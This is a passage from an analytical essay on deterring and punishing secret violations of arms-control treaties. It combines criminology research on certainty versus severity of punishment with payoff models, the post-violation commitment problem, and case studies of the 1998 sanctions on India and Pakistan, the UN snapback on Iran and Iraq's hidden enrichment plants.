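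Because only the product of q and L matters in the condition, it seems a treaty could be enforced cheaply by spending little on detection and threatening a very severe penalty. Becker found that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society likewise saves money by convicting very few and punishing them very harshly. But people with experience of the courts commonly thought that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and early studies of seven American felonies usually found the same. In Becker's model, this means that offenders like risk. A state that also likes risk would prefer a 10 percent chance of a penalty of 133 to an 80 percent chance of a penalty of 16.6, although the expected penalty is the same.

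Later research also favours certainty over severity. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work from the US National Institute of Justice, describes the certainty of getting caught as "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin notes that the evidence is almost entirely about the chance of arrest, and much of it comes from putting more police on the street. Officers who stand guard deter a robber before anything happens, which is closer to deterrence by denial than by punishment. Nagin finds limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters crime. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, but there was less change in crimes such as fraud, which a secret weapons programme more closely resembles.

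A more recent Danish case is better evidence that late punishment can deter. Laboratory work takes weeks, so a DNA match cannot interrupt a burglary, but it can identify the burglar afterwards. In 2005 Denmark extended its DNA database to people charged with any offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. The share of charged offenders whom the police registered rose from 4 percent in May to almost 40 percent in October. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, used the change to compare otherwise similar people, and found that registration reduced reoffending within a year by up to 42 percent. Yet it made the police only 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to identify the offender in a given crime. Anker and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent increase in the chance of detection reduces crime by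 2.7 percent over three years. Offenders may also have overestimated the database, in which case they were deterred more by their belief that they would be caught than by the actual increase in detection.

The evidence that harsher punishment deters is weaker. Nagin singles out five convincing studies of imprisonment. Three found no deterrent effect, either from longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, or from the harsher treatment that begins when offenders become legal adults. The fourth found that California's "three strikes" law, which threatens at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence, reduced arrests among people with two strikes by about 20 percent. In the fifth, the threat of even a short time in jail persuaded many people to pay overdue fines. Nagin concludes that the first increments of punishment deter much more than additions to an already long sentence.

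Research on the speed of punishment is scarce, and its results are mixed. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, studied speed cameras near Prague, where administrative problems delayed some tickets by up to three months. A ticket reduced a driver's likelihood of speeding by 34 to 44 percent, and a late ticket worked as well as a prompt one, which surprised the economists and criminologists they had surveyed. But drivers who received late tickets were 7 to 9 percent less likely to pay on time, perhaps because the delay made the authorities look ineffective. In England and Wales, Abramovaite and colleagues compared 41 police areas from 1994 to 2008. Faster justice reduced theft but not burglary, longer sentences reduced burglary but not theft, and a higher detection rate reduced both. None of the three had a significant effect on violence.

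If slow enforcement looks weak, a delay lowers q as well as d. Suppose a violator thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that the other governments will drop the matter. Over three years, q falls from 0.8 to 0.58, and the penalty needed in the first example rises from 16.6 to 22.8.

### Why the findings may not carry over to states

When researchers find that a higher chance of arrest deters crime, they are studying people who, if caught, face police, prosecutors and courts whose job is to punish, and often disgrace among friends and employers. Punishing a state that violates a treaty is left to other governments, any of which may prefer to do nothing. These findings are therefore weak evidence about whether detection deters violations when a treaty's parties are good at finding them but unlikely to punish them.

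The weak results for severity may not apply to treaties either. Most of those studies compared long sentences with longer ones. Treaty violators may expect almost no penalty, and if Nagin is right about diminishing returns, a first serious penalty could deter them considerably.

States may also calculate more carefully than most criminals. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) assumes that a violator plans its violation strategically, which is more plausible for a government than for someone acting in anger. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review written for an American project on strategic deterrence, reports that punishment deters economically motivated crimes such as burglary better than crimes committed in the heat of the moment. But it also describes deterrence effects as generally weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived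 risk explained only about 5 percent of the variation in drug use.

Tyler also cites an estimate that a risk below about 30 percent has little or no effect on behaviour. If governments behave the same way, the bottom row of the table is too optimistic, because no penalty, however severe, would make up for a chance of punishment of only 20 percent. Mears and Stafford also suspect that severe punishment may achieve little when it is unlikely, and they think it is still unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters at all. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025) identifies five ways in which punishment can reduce crime and eight in which it can increase it, but the evidence for many of them is mixed.

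The risk of punishment is also harder to judge for treaty violations. Tyler notes that drunk driving fell after a publicised crackdown, then returned to its old level once drivers realised that the true risk was low. Drivers could learn this from thousands of cases, whereas governments have only a handful of exposed treaty violations to learn from, and a government can explain away the ones that ended badly for the violator.

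The policing method most like a treaty is focused deterrence, in which the authorities warn a few known groups directly. In Boston, as Nagin describes, police called in members of violent gangs and told them that the whole gang would face every available legal penalty for any serious violence. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, a review of 50 evaluations, found 23 percent less crime where the authorities used this method. A reduction of that size is a considerable success for a city, but it would leave most of the danger in place for a treaty that a single violation could ruin.

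## Penalties that restore the balance and penalties that go beyond it

The condition for late punishment shows how large a penalty has to be, but governments can't choose a penalty of any size. In his 1960 memorandum, Iklé divided the consequences of a detected violation into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. Even if other governments are certain to impose these consequences, the violator may gain more than it loses.

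### World opinion and political reactions

Woodrow Wilson believed that world public opinion would compel states to comply with the League of Nations if they would not do so willingly. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a study from an American institute sceptical of arms control, uses Germany as a counterexample. Almost all German politicians, industrialists and military leaders supported the secret rearmament that the Treaty of Versailles forbade, and they helped to hide it, so disapproval abroad had little support within Germany. Dodge adds that in an autocracy the public may not know about a violation or may have no influence over it.

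Iklé also doubted that world opinion would quickly lead to political or military changes that hurt the violator. One reason he gave, in a passage that Roberts quotes, was that "memory is so short". Short memory especially helps a violator that is detected late, because a bad reputation that fades in two years does little harm compared with a gain that lasts ten.

The public also needs evidence that it will accept as authoritative and impartial. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia but failed to persuade its allies. According to Roberts, many of them concluded they could not trust American evidence. *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962) suggests that an international consensus may do more to correct minor violations than to settle major ones.

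The injured country can also react politically, by breaking off talks, cutting trade or blocking the violator's diplomatic aims. Iklé saw a role for such sanctions but expected them to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. This limits their value, since a cautious government is less likely to cheat. Political and economic sanctions also don't reduce the military value of a secret weapon, and Iklé thought they were unlikely to work without military measures.

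### Restoring the balance

Restorative measures return the injured side to the position it would have had without the treaty. If a state secretly tests nuclear weapons under a test ban, for example, the injured side can start testing again. This helps protect the injured side, but Iklé thought it a poor deterrent, because a violator who gets caught is no worse off than before the treaty, and one who escapes detection or a response is better off.

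Suppose a state values both complying with the treaty and having no treaty at 0. An undetected violation is worth 10. If the other side detects a violation and restores the balance in time, the violator is back at 0. If detection is late, the violator has a head start worth 4 until the other side catches up. The table gives the expected value of cheating.

| Chance of detection | Balance restored in time | Balance restored late |
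|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Complying is worth 0 in every row. With a timely response, cheating is worth more than complying unless detection is certain, and even then the state loses nothing by cheating. With a late response, cheating is worth more than complying even when detection is certain.

In the example, cheating costs nothing. A real secret programme costs money, which the violator loses if the other side cancels the advantage. If that loss is 1, a 91 percent chance of a timely response is enough to deter, so Iklé's objection is slightly too strong when detection is timely. But when detection is late, the violator still gains 3 overall, because the head start is worth more than the lost money.

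Finkelstein had a higher opinion of restorative measures than Iklé did. He thought punishment was probably the least important and least convincing reason to respond to a violation. He cared more that governments could correct the imbalance, and that a potential violator who knew this would expect to gain less. The response did not have to copy the violation. An injured government might, for instance, do more research on missile defence. But Finkelstein admitted that there may be no way to reduce the gain from some violations. If a rival had already secretly deployed enough weapons to overturn the balance of deterrence, learning of it would do the victims little good.

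Governments can design a treaty to keep the head start small. In April 1962 the United States proposed that both superpowers cut their major weapons by 30 percent over three years, in annual steps of 10 percent. As Finkelstein explains, if one side failed to disarm, the other would risk a disadvantage of less than 10 percent in any one year.

A country can also keep the means of response in reserve. Before the Senate approved New START, the State Department argued that the United States could answer Russian cheating by loading many more warheads onto its missiles and bombers. Dodge complains that the United States did not load them when Russia violated the treaty. Still, a country with such a reserve can restore the balance sooner than one that has to build new weapons.

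### When the collapse of the treaty is a penalty

The phrase "tails we're even" rests on the assumption, also made in the table, that the violator values having the treaty no more than not having it. Many states sign treaties because they prefer mutual restraint to an open arms race. If such a state cheats and the other side responds by abandoning the treaty, the violator loses something it wanted.

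Suppose the treaty is worth 6 to the state and the other figures stay the same. Complying is now worth 6, and an undiscovered violation is worth 16, because the state still benefits from its rival's restraint and gains 10 from cheating. A violation that the rival answers in time is worth 0. The state therefore complies if the chance of detection is at least 10/16, or about 63 percent. If late detection gives the violator a head start worth 4, the required chance rises to 10/12, or about 83 percent.

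Let T be what the treaty is worth to the state compared with having no treaty, and H the value of the head start. The state complies if

q ≥ G / (G + T − H),

provided that T is at least as large as H. If the head start is worth more than the treaty, even certain detection will not deter.

Lippitz and Strait assumed that a state caught violating a treaty ends up worse off than if it had complied. If the response merely restores the balance, this holds only when the state prefers the treaty to having none. Gan's illustrative payoffs for a pause in AI development contain the same preference.

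That preference is reasonable for a state that expects an arms race to leave everyone worse off. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who advised the American president on science, described such a race in his foreword to *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. He thought each year of competition would make the United States less secure, and that neither superpower would lag behind the other for long in developing a new weapon. If Soviet leaders agreed, they would expect a secret violation to bring them a brief advantage followed by a more dangerous race, so T would be large and H small. But leaders who expected to win the race would see little penalty in the treaty's collapse, and those with a finished secret weapon have more reason than most to expect to win.

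Some states would prefer no treaty at all. The National Institute for Public Policy found that governments are more likely to violate agreements that others forced them to accept. Germany's military leaders and much of its public, for example, never accepted the Treaty of Versailles as legitimate. For such a state T is negative, so it gains when the treaty ends, even if the other side detects the violation immediately.

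The treaty's collapse is also a weak penalty if the violator's main worry is a country outside the treaty. *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (2014), the record of a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing in July 2014, has Iklé's question as its subtitle. In *Future of the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, testimony to the same subcommittee that day, Thomas (2014) objected that the treaty barred two countries from having certain missiles and gave no protection against others that built them. Thomas was considering the treaty's value to the United States, but a Russian government worried about its neighbours' missiles could reason in the same way and would then have less to lose from the treaty's end.

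Finally, the violator has little to fear from a renewed arms race if the injured side does not want the forbidden weapon. The United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons in 1969, and Roberts is sure that it would not respond to a Russian violation of the ban by rebuilding its arsenal. It would have to respond in other ways, such as by improving its defences.

### The double sacrifice

Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if there had been no treaty, so they can deter even a state that places no value on the treaty. Iklé expected the injured side to take such measures because the violation would change how it saw its rival. Without a treaty, a government arms itself against a rival whose intentions are uncertain. If that rival secretly breaks an agreement, the government has much less doubt about the rival's hostility. It may then abandon negotiated restraint and spend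 more on defence than it would have without a treaty. A state considering a violation therefore has to weigh the short-term gain against the risk of a long-term military reversal.

In the first example, the treaty was worth nothing to the violator and the head start was worth 4. If the injured side's military build-up costs the violator 10, a violator who gets caught ends up at −6, and a 63 percent chance of detection is enough to deter. If the build-up takes three years to impose that cost and the violator discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the required chance rises to 74 percent. These figures assume that the head start does not let the violator win a war or dictate terms before the build-up is complete.

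The threat deters only if potential violators see the injured side's determination before they cheat. Iklé wrote that the injured side must be ready to make a "double sacrifice" by paying more for defence and risking sharper military competition. The National Institute for Public Policy advises governments to identify likely violations and responses in advance and to let the other side know they are doing so. It concedes that a government may be reluctant to admit it is preparing for its treaty partner to cheat. Such preparation would also help the government respond faster and so reduce the violator's head start.

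The injured country's taxpayers bear the financial cost, even though their government kept its promise. The competition may also make them less safe. Finkelstein warned that strong responses could increase tension and the risk of war, and he considered denouncing an agreement a fairly extreme step because it could restart the arms race. He also expected governments to want unambiguous evidence before taking such risks. Waiting for that evidence delays the response, which can increase the violator's head start.

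If Wiesner was right about arms races, the double sacrifice is greatest where the treaty's collapse would deter best, because both sides would fear an open race and the injured side would harm itself by starting one. Acton (2014) argued in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation* against calls for the Obama administration to retaliate by leaving that treaty or others, and thought there were better options. A government can keep a treaty and still increase its defences in ways the treaty allows, but it then gives up the penalty of ending mutual restraint.

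### What had changed by 2001

Iklé wrote about one proposed treaty and expected the injured country to do most of the punishing. When Roberts returned to the question forty years later, the United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many with their own procedures for dealing with suspected violations. The Standing Consultative Commission, for example, considered complaints under the American-Soviet agreements of 1972, but Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, called it "a diplomatic carpet" for hiding Soviet violations.

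Roberts thought governments had learned more about how to use sanctions. They acted alone less often, and they could target particular companies engaged in illicit weapons work. The treaty banning chemical weapons restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that refuse to join. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, credited sanctions with helping to bring about the 1994 agreement on North Korea's nuclear programme. Such sanctions can add to a violator's losses without an arms build-up, so they may spare the injured side part of the double sacrifice.

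The violators had changed too. Roberts regarded Iraq and North Korea as the most serious cases, and thought their leaders had even less reason to cooperate than Soviet leaders, because confrontation with the United States helped to legitimise their rule at home. In Iklé's terms, they were adventurous violators, on whom sanctions were likely to have less effect. They were also much weaker than the Soviet Union, however. When Iklé wrote, the prospect of mutual nuclear destruction ruled out a military attack as punishment, but Roberts could include pre-emptive strikes among the possible responses to a violation that threatened peace.

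As more countries joined each treaty, more governments could help punish a violator, but fewer of them had a direct interest in doing so. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

When treaty bodies and coalitions fail, responsibility passes to the UN Security Council. Roberts describes it as the final arbiter of enforcement and withdrawal under the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a role that Iklé hardly anticipated. In 1992 its five permanent members declared that they would treat the spread of such weapons as a threat to peace, the language the Council uses to justify force. The Council can therefore authorise penalties that go far beyond restoring the situation before a treaty. But any permanent member can veto them, even when it is the suspected violator,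 and Roberts notes doubts about whether Russia and China were complying with the biological weapons ban.

Roberts found the Council's record disappointing. Its members agreed at first that Iraq had to give up its forbidden weapons, then divided as some put renewed oil trade ahead of disarmament. Russia often defined its role by opposing Washington, while China was reluctant to interfere in other countries' affairs. The United States was only weakly committed to working through the Council. Roberts saw no good substitute elsewhere in the UN and expected reliance on American action alone to be short-lived and to make later coalitions harder to build.

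He still thought the permanent members might act, because their special status rests on the belief that they can keep the peace, and open defiance by Iraq or North Korea would call that belief into question. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006. The National Institute for Public Policy reports that North Korea ignored the Council's resolutions demanding an end to its nuclear and missile programmes.

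## Whether the injured side would still punish after a violation has succeeded

The penalties most likely to deter a violation also harm the governments that impose them. Before a violation this harm hardly matters, because a government never has to carry out a threat that works. After a violation the government faces what strategists call a commitment problem. It has to decide again whether to punish, when the violator already has its gain and punishment can't take it back.

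### The decision after the violation

Suppose the violator gains 10 from a violation and the injured side loses 8. The injured side has threatened a penalty that would make the violator lose 20. Imposing it would make the injured side lose another 3, through reduced trade or extra defence spending. The table shows how each side ends up, with compliance counted as zero.

| Course of events | Violator | Injured side |
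|---|---|---|
| The violator complies | 0 | 0 |
| It violates, and the injured side punishes | −10 | −11 |
| It violates, and the injured side does nothing | 10 | −8 |

The injured side decides last, and by then it has lost 8 whatever it does. It would lose another 3 by punishing, so it does better to leave the violator alone. A violator who works this out expects to gain 10 and goes ahead. The threat does not deter the violation, even though the penalty is twice the gain and detection is certain.

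A threat to respond in time is easier to believe than a threat to punish later. If the injured side can spend 3 to avert a loss of 8, it has a reason to act. Late punishment averts nothing, so the injured side would not choose to carry it out when the time came, and the threat is not credible. Even a sincere threat may not be carried out. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, observes that nations have bluffed but have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds.

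A real violator cannot be sure what the injured side will do. In the example, it would comply if it thought the chance of punishment was at least 50 percent. Doubling the penalty to 40 would lower the required chance to 25 percent, but if that also doubled the burden on the injured side, the violator might conclude that nobody would carry out the punishment. Becker's combination of rare and very harsh punishment relies on courts that carry out whatever sentence the law sets. Governments that punish other governments bear the burden themselves, so a harsher threat can deter less than a milder one.

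### Why governments hold back

The simplest reason the injured side might not punish a violation is cost. Sanctions close markets to a country's own exporters, and an arms build-up takes money from other programmes. These costs recur every year while public anger about the violation fades, so Iklé doubted that governments would keep sanctions up.

A government may also want something from the violator, such as trade, a military base or help against a third country. That can stop it from imposing even a penalty that would be easy to impose. These interests can change for reasons unrelated to the treaty, so if the violator waits, the governments that would have punished it may come to need something from it.

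The gain itself may protect the violator. A state that has secretly built nuclear weapons becomes more dangerous to confront, unlike a burglar, who is no harder to arrest after a successful theft. The state need not be stronger than its opponents to deter them. Schelling gives the example of Hungary in 1956, when Western governments did not challenge the Soviet Union. In his account, the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary seemed not worth the risk, even though Western governments did not think a war would hurt them more than it would hurt the Soviet bloc.

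Each reason needs a different remedy. If allies compensated exporters for lost sales, sanctions would become cheaper, but the governments imposing them would still have as much reason to fear a new weapon. This fear is likely to grow with the size of the violator's gain, so the violations that matter most may be the hardest to punish.

### Small gains that others let stand

A *fait accompli* is a gain that a state takes without asking, leaving others to accept it or try to reverse it. In *Taking Territory*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2026) finds, from 175 cases he compiled, that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small, targeted seizures of land have persisted. According to the summary of the book by Dartmouth's Dickey Center (2026), states that attempted conquest before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, whereas today they more often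 seize a small region and then try to avoid a war.

A fait accompli works if the victim would rather lose the land than fight for it. In a briefing published by NSI (2018), an American research company, Altman warned that a country able to deter an all-out attack may still fail to deter a fait accompli. A threat of major war is much harder to believe over the loss of a few villages than when the homeland is at stake. But Altman also ranked a miscalculated fait accompli as the most probable route to war between the United States and either Russia or China.

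The comparison with treaties has limits. A count of the seizures that happened does not measure how many others a threat prevented. A state can also plan to retake seized land, as Altman recommends, but it cannot undo what another state's engineers have learned from a secret test.

His other main recommendation, the tripwire, is also hard to apply to treaty violations. A tripwire is a small force, such as the Western garrisons in West Berlin, placed where an attacker would have to fight it. If its soldiers were killed, their government would find it very hard to stay out of the war. A state that builds a secret weapon at home meets no foreign soldiers. Resident inspectors are the nearest equivalent, since expelling them is an open provocation, but a violator with a hidden site doesn't need to expel them.

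### Reasons to punish anyway

The table leaves out the possibility that punishing one violator deters others. Suppose the penalty makes each of five other states 10 percentage points less likely to commit a similar violation, in which the injured side would again lose 8. Punishing then prevents an expected loss of 4, which is more than the 3 the injured side loses by punishing, so the threat becomes credible. With only three such states, the expected loss prevented is 2.4, and the injured side does better to do nothing.

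Concern for reputation therefore gives a government the most reason to punish when a treaty has many possible violators and a long future. It gives little reason to punish the last likely violator, or one whose gain is so large that it can dictate terms from then on. Punishment also deters other states only if they see the case as relevant to them. A government that punishes a weak country has not shown that it would confront a strong one. And because every party benefits from the example, each would prefer that another carry out the punishment.

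Punishment can also slow the violator's next step. An embargo on machine parts may keep a state with two bombs from building twenty. The injured side benefits directly from the embargo even if no one else is watching, so a violator has good reason to expect one. But the embargo will not deter a state that wanted only two bombs.

A government can also commit itself in advance, the solution that interested Schelling most. He thought the United States had to put itself in a position where it could not help reacting, or where not reacting would be too damaging. A declaration would not be enough, because Soviet leaders would expect Americans to reconsider and find a way to give them "one more chance". His model is an army that burns the bridge behind it in view of the enemy, who must then decide whether to attack knowing that the army cannot retreat. He thought that when deterrence failed, it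 was usually because an opponent believed it saw an option that the American government had forgotten to close.

He illustrates the advantage with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which the party who could still have prevented an accident is responsible for it. When both sides want to avoid a clash, the side that leaves the other with the last chance to stop often has the advantage. A completed violation gives the violator this advantage, because only the injured side can still avoid the clash. If the penalty were automatic, the violator would have the last chance to avoid it, before committing the violation.

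Automatic penalties can punish a state for an act it did not commit if the evidence is wrong, and they leave no room for a settlement that both sides would prefer. They are also hard to guarantee, because the people who write a law or resolution can usually change it, and others can refuse to apply it. The United States tried such a penalty against India and Pakistan, and the UN Security Council tried one against Iran.

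### American sanctions on India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices in May 1998. Neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the tests broke none of their treaty obligations. Both governments announced their tests, so Washington did not have to argue over evidence. The case is therefore a fairly clean test of whether a government will punish a weapons program that has already succeeded, though the United States was not the country most threatened by the new weapons.

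American law had already fixed the response. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* explains that the Glenn Amendment of 1994 requires the president to impose economic and military sanctions for certain kinds of proliferation, including the explosion of a nuclear device by a state that the law does not count as a nuclear-weapon state. No president had used the law before, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Sanctions Against India; Arms Export Control Act; Impact on Exports*.

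President Clinton reported India's tests to Congress on 13 May and Pakistan's on 30 May, and further trade measures followed on 18 June, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *India and Pakistan*. Zee News' *US clarifies modifications in India-Pakistan sanctions* reports that the sanctions cut off foreign aid, government credit and loan guarantees, and barred exports of arms and some civilian goods with military uses. They also required the United States to oppose international loans to the two countries except for basic human needs.

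Congress began to relax the sanctions within about six weeks after they were imposed on Pakistan. Pakistan was a large buyer of wheat, and the sanctions blocked the government credit that supported American farm exports. On 14 July 1998 a law exempted that credit, which let American wheat farmers take part in that summer's auctions (Congressional Research Service, 2001). The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* describes Congress as abandoning with "dizzying speed" sanctions it had recently supported.

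In October 1998 Congress let the president waive most of the other economic sanctions for a year. *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* (Medalia and Rennack, 1998) sets out Washington's options at that point: maintain or broaden the sanctions, trade waivers for specific acts of restraint, or concentrate on getting Pakistan to sign the test ban first. Clinton eased some sanctions that November and formally used the waiver on 1 December. A year later Congress gave him authority to waive sanctions on both countries indefinitely, and he first used it in October 1999, the Congressional Research Service reports.

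The United States lifted the rest for a reason unrelated to the tests, which was that it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 22 September President Bush waived the remaining Glenn Amendment sanctions, three years and four months after Clinton had imposed the first ones. Pakistan still faced separate sanctions because its army had seized power in 1999. On 17 October Congress voted to let the president waive those too, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001).

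The automatic part of the law worked, and the president imposed the sanctions within days, without a debate over whether India was too important to offend. But although the law took the decision away from the president, Congress could still amend it. Congress did so in 1998 because of wheat farmers, and Bush lifted the remaining sanctions in 2001 because of the war in Afghanistan. Neither reason depended on the new weapons making India or Pakistan too dangerous to punish.

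As Senator Richard Lugar observed soon afterwards, the threat of sanctions had deterred neither country. India might have doubted that Washington would apply a law it had never used. Pakistan had less reason to doubt it, because it tested about two weeks after Clinton had imposed the sanctions on India. Its leaders must have expected the penalty to be bearable or brief, or thought that leaving India's tests unanswered would be worse. The case does not show which of these explanations is right, and if the last one is, even a lasting penalty would not have deterred Pakistan.

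A penalty's power to deter depends heavily on how long the violator expects it to last. Suppose sanctions cost a violator 4 at the end of each year, and the violator discounts the future at 10 percent a year. If the sanctions last forever, their present cost is 40. If the first year is certain but the sanctions have only an even chance of surviving into each further year, the expected present cost falls to 6.7. To outweigh a gain of 10, they need a better than 70 percent chance of renewal every year. A violator who had watched Congress in the summer of 1998 would probably have doubted that the chance was that high.

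Congress allowed the penalties for the first tests to be waived indefinitely, but under the U.S. Code the waivers lapse automatically if either country explodes another nuclear device. A future president would then need new legislation to avoid imposing the penalties. Neither country has tested since 1998. That record is consistent with deterrence but doesn't prove it, because both may have had enough other reasons to stop, including the data they had already collected.

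### The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators expected that Russia or China might veto any later attempt to punish Iran, so they designed a way to restore sanctions that neither country could block with a veto. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a party to the deal could complain that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The earlier UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief, and Britain, France or the United States could veto that continuation. Diplomats called the mechanism "snapback".

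A state still had to trigger the snapback. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. In August 2020 the United States asked for the snapback, but most members of the Council rejected the request because the United States had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany waited until August 2025 to trigger it, less than two months before the mechanism was due to expire on 18 October, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). By then about six years had passed since Iran first exceeded the limits.

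On 26 September 2025 the Council rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend sanctions relief by six months, UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported. Nine members voted against it and two abstained. According to the European governments, the sanctions returned on 28 September. Among other things, they freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal* (2026).

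Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, so they denied that the sanctions had returned. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," the Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyansky told the Council (RFE/RL, 2025). Russia, China and Iran argued that the European complaint was legally flawed and that all UN sanctions had therefore ended for good on 18 October. In the same report, the Iran analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu said he would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel of experts that monitors enforcement.

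The snapback had formally restored both the panel of experts and the Council committee that oversees the sanctions. But the Council appoints the experts by consensus, so Russia and China could block appointments without a veto. Security Council Report says that in April 2026 they rejected the UN secretariat's candidates and opposed an American request to update the sanctions list. The dispute spread to unrelated business, and by August it had delayed the appointment of committee chairs for eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

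In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years (Kossaify 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). The committee that should have helped the Council respond had no chair and no experts (The National 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later, on 17 September, the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate of the committee's expert panel, which had gone its whole first year without members. Eleven Council members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

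States can also break sanctions in secret, so losing the panel created a second verification problem. The American government accuses Russia of supplying attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026, in breach of one of the restored resolutions, according to an editorial by the state broadcaster VOA. Russia maintains that the resolution no longer applies. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that two permanent members can severely weaken the sanctions in practice by opposing them, whatever the sanctions' legal status.

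Western governments have looked for ways around the Council. AP reported that France suggested it might form a monitoring team with Germany, Britain and the United States, like the one set up after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024. By 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions on Iran (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Such a body could publish evidence but would have no obvious way to make Russia or China act on it.

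The snapback shows that governments can write a rule that lets them impose a penalty without being blocked by a veto, but that they need continuing cooperation to enforce the penalty. It is weaker evidence about whether the threat of a penalty deters violations. Iran exceeded the limits while the snapback was available, but the American withdrawal had already taken away much of its reward for complying, and restoring UN sanctions would have added less because Iran was already under sanctions.

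Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a wider war in February 2026, which suggests that some governments will accept severe consequences to stop a rival. But Iran had not built a nuclear weapon, so the attacks are better evidence about prevention than about punishment after a violation has succeeded. Even without a nuclear weapon, Iran could harm its attackers and others by striking countries across the region and effectively closing the Strait of Hormuz to shipping.

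The war also showed that an automatic penalty can be hard to end. On 14 June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that opened 60 days of negotiations, although by September AP described the war as stalemated. Iran wanted economic relief, and Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) explained that it could legally come only through the divided Security Council. To pass a resolution lifting the sanctions, either Russia and China would have to accept that the sanctions existed, or the Western members would have to find wording that avoided the question. If a violator doubts that compliance will bring relief, it has less reason to give up what it gained.

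## What followed when arms violations were discovered late

Iraq, the Soviet Union, North Korea and Russia each broke an arms treaty in secret, and other governments were sure of it only years after the work had begun. The consequences ranged from a ruined economy to almost nothing. Only Iraq lost what it had built, much of it in a war that began for another reason.

### Iraq's hidden enrichment plants

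Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. According to *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021), Iraq responded by intensifying its weapons programme. It spent the next decade building secret plants to enrich uranium.

Other governments learned how large the programme was only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of early 1991. The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear sites and materials. In its declaration of 27 April, Iraq listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, and a plant that processed uranium ore. It left out its enrichment plants and the sites where it was developing the weapon, according to IAEA reports reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Inspectors found these facilities over the following months. Australia's delegate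 told the IAEA's board that this was the first such violation in the treaty's history.

Iraq had not yet made enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. A history by the physicist David Albright, published by exportcontrols.info, indicates that Iraq would have produced large amounts by the mid-1990s. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. That might have given it a single bomb sooner, but the war interrupted the work.

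The IAEA had missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme for about a decade, but the response was already under way when inspectors found it. The UN Security Council had imposed a trade embargo in August 1990, and a coalition had gone to war in January 1991, both because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. In April 1991 the Council made lifting the embargo conditional on disarmament, so the embargo now penalised the weapons as well as the invasion. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, other governments would have had to find the programme and then agree on a response, and Iraq might have finished in the meantime.

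The embargo lasted almost 13 years. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, Iraq's economy reached its lowest point in 1995. Saddam Hussein then accepted a UN plan that let Iraq sell oil to buy food. Iraq also lost its nuclear plants. A paper the IAEA circulated in 1997 attributes their destruction partly to the war and partly to inspectors, who also removed the programme's technical reports. By 1998 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still produce practical amounts of weapon-usable material.

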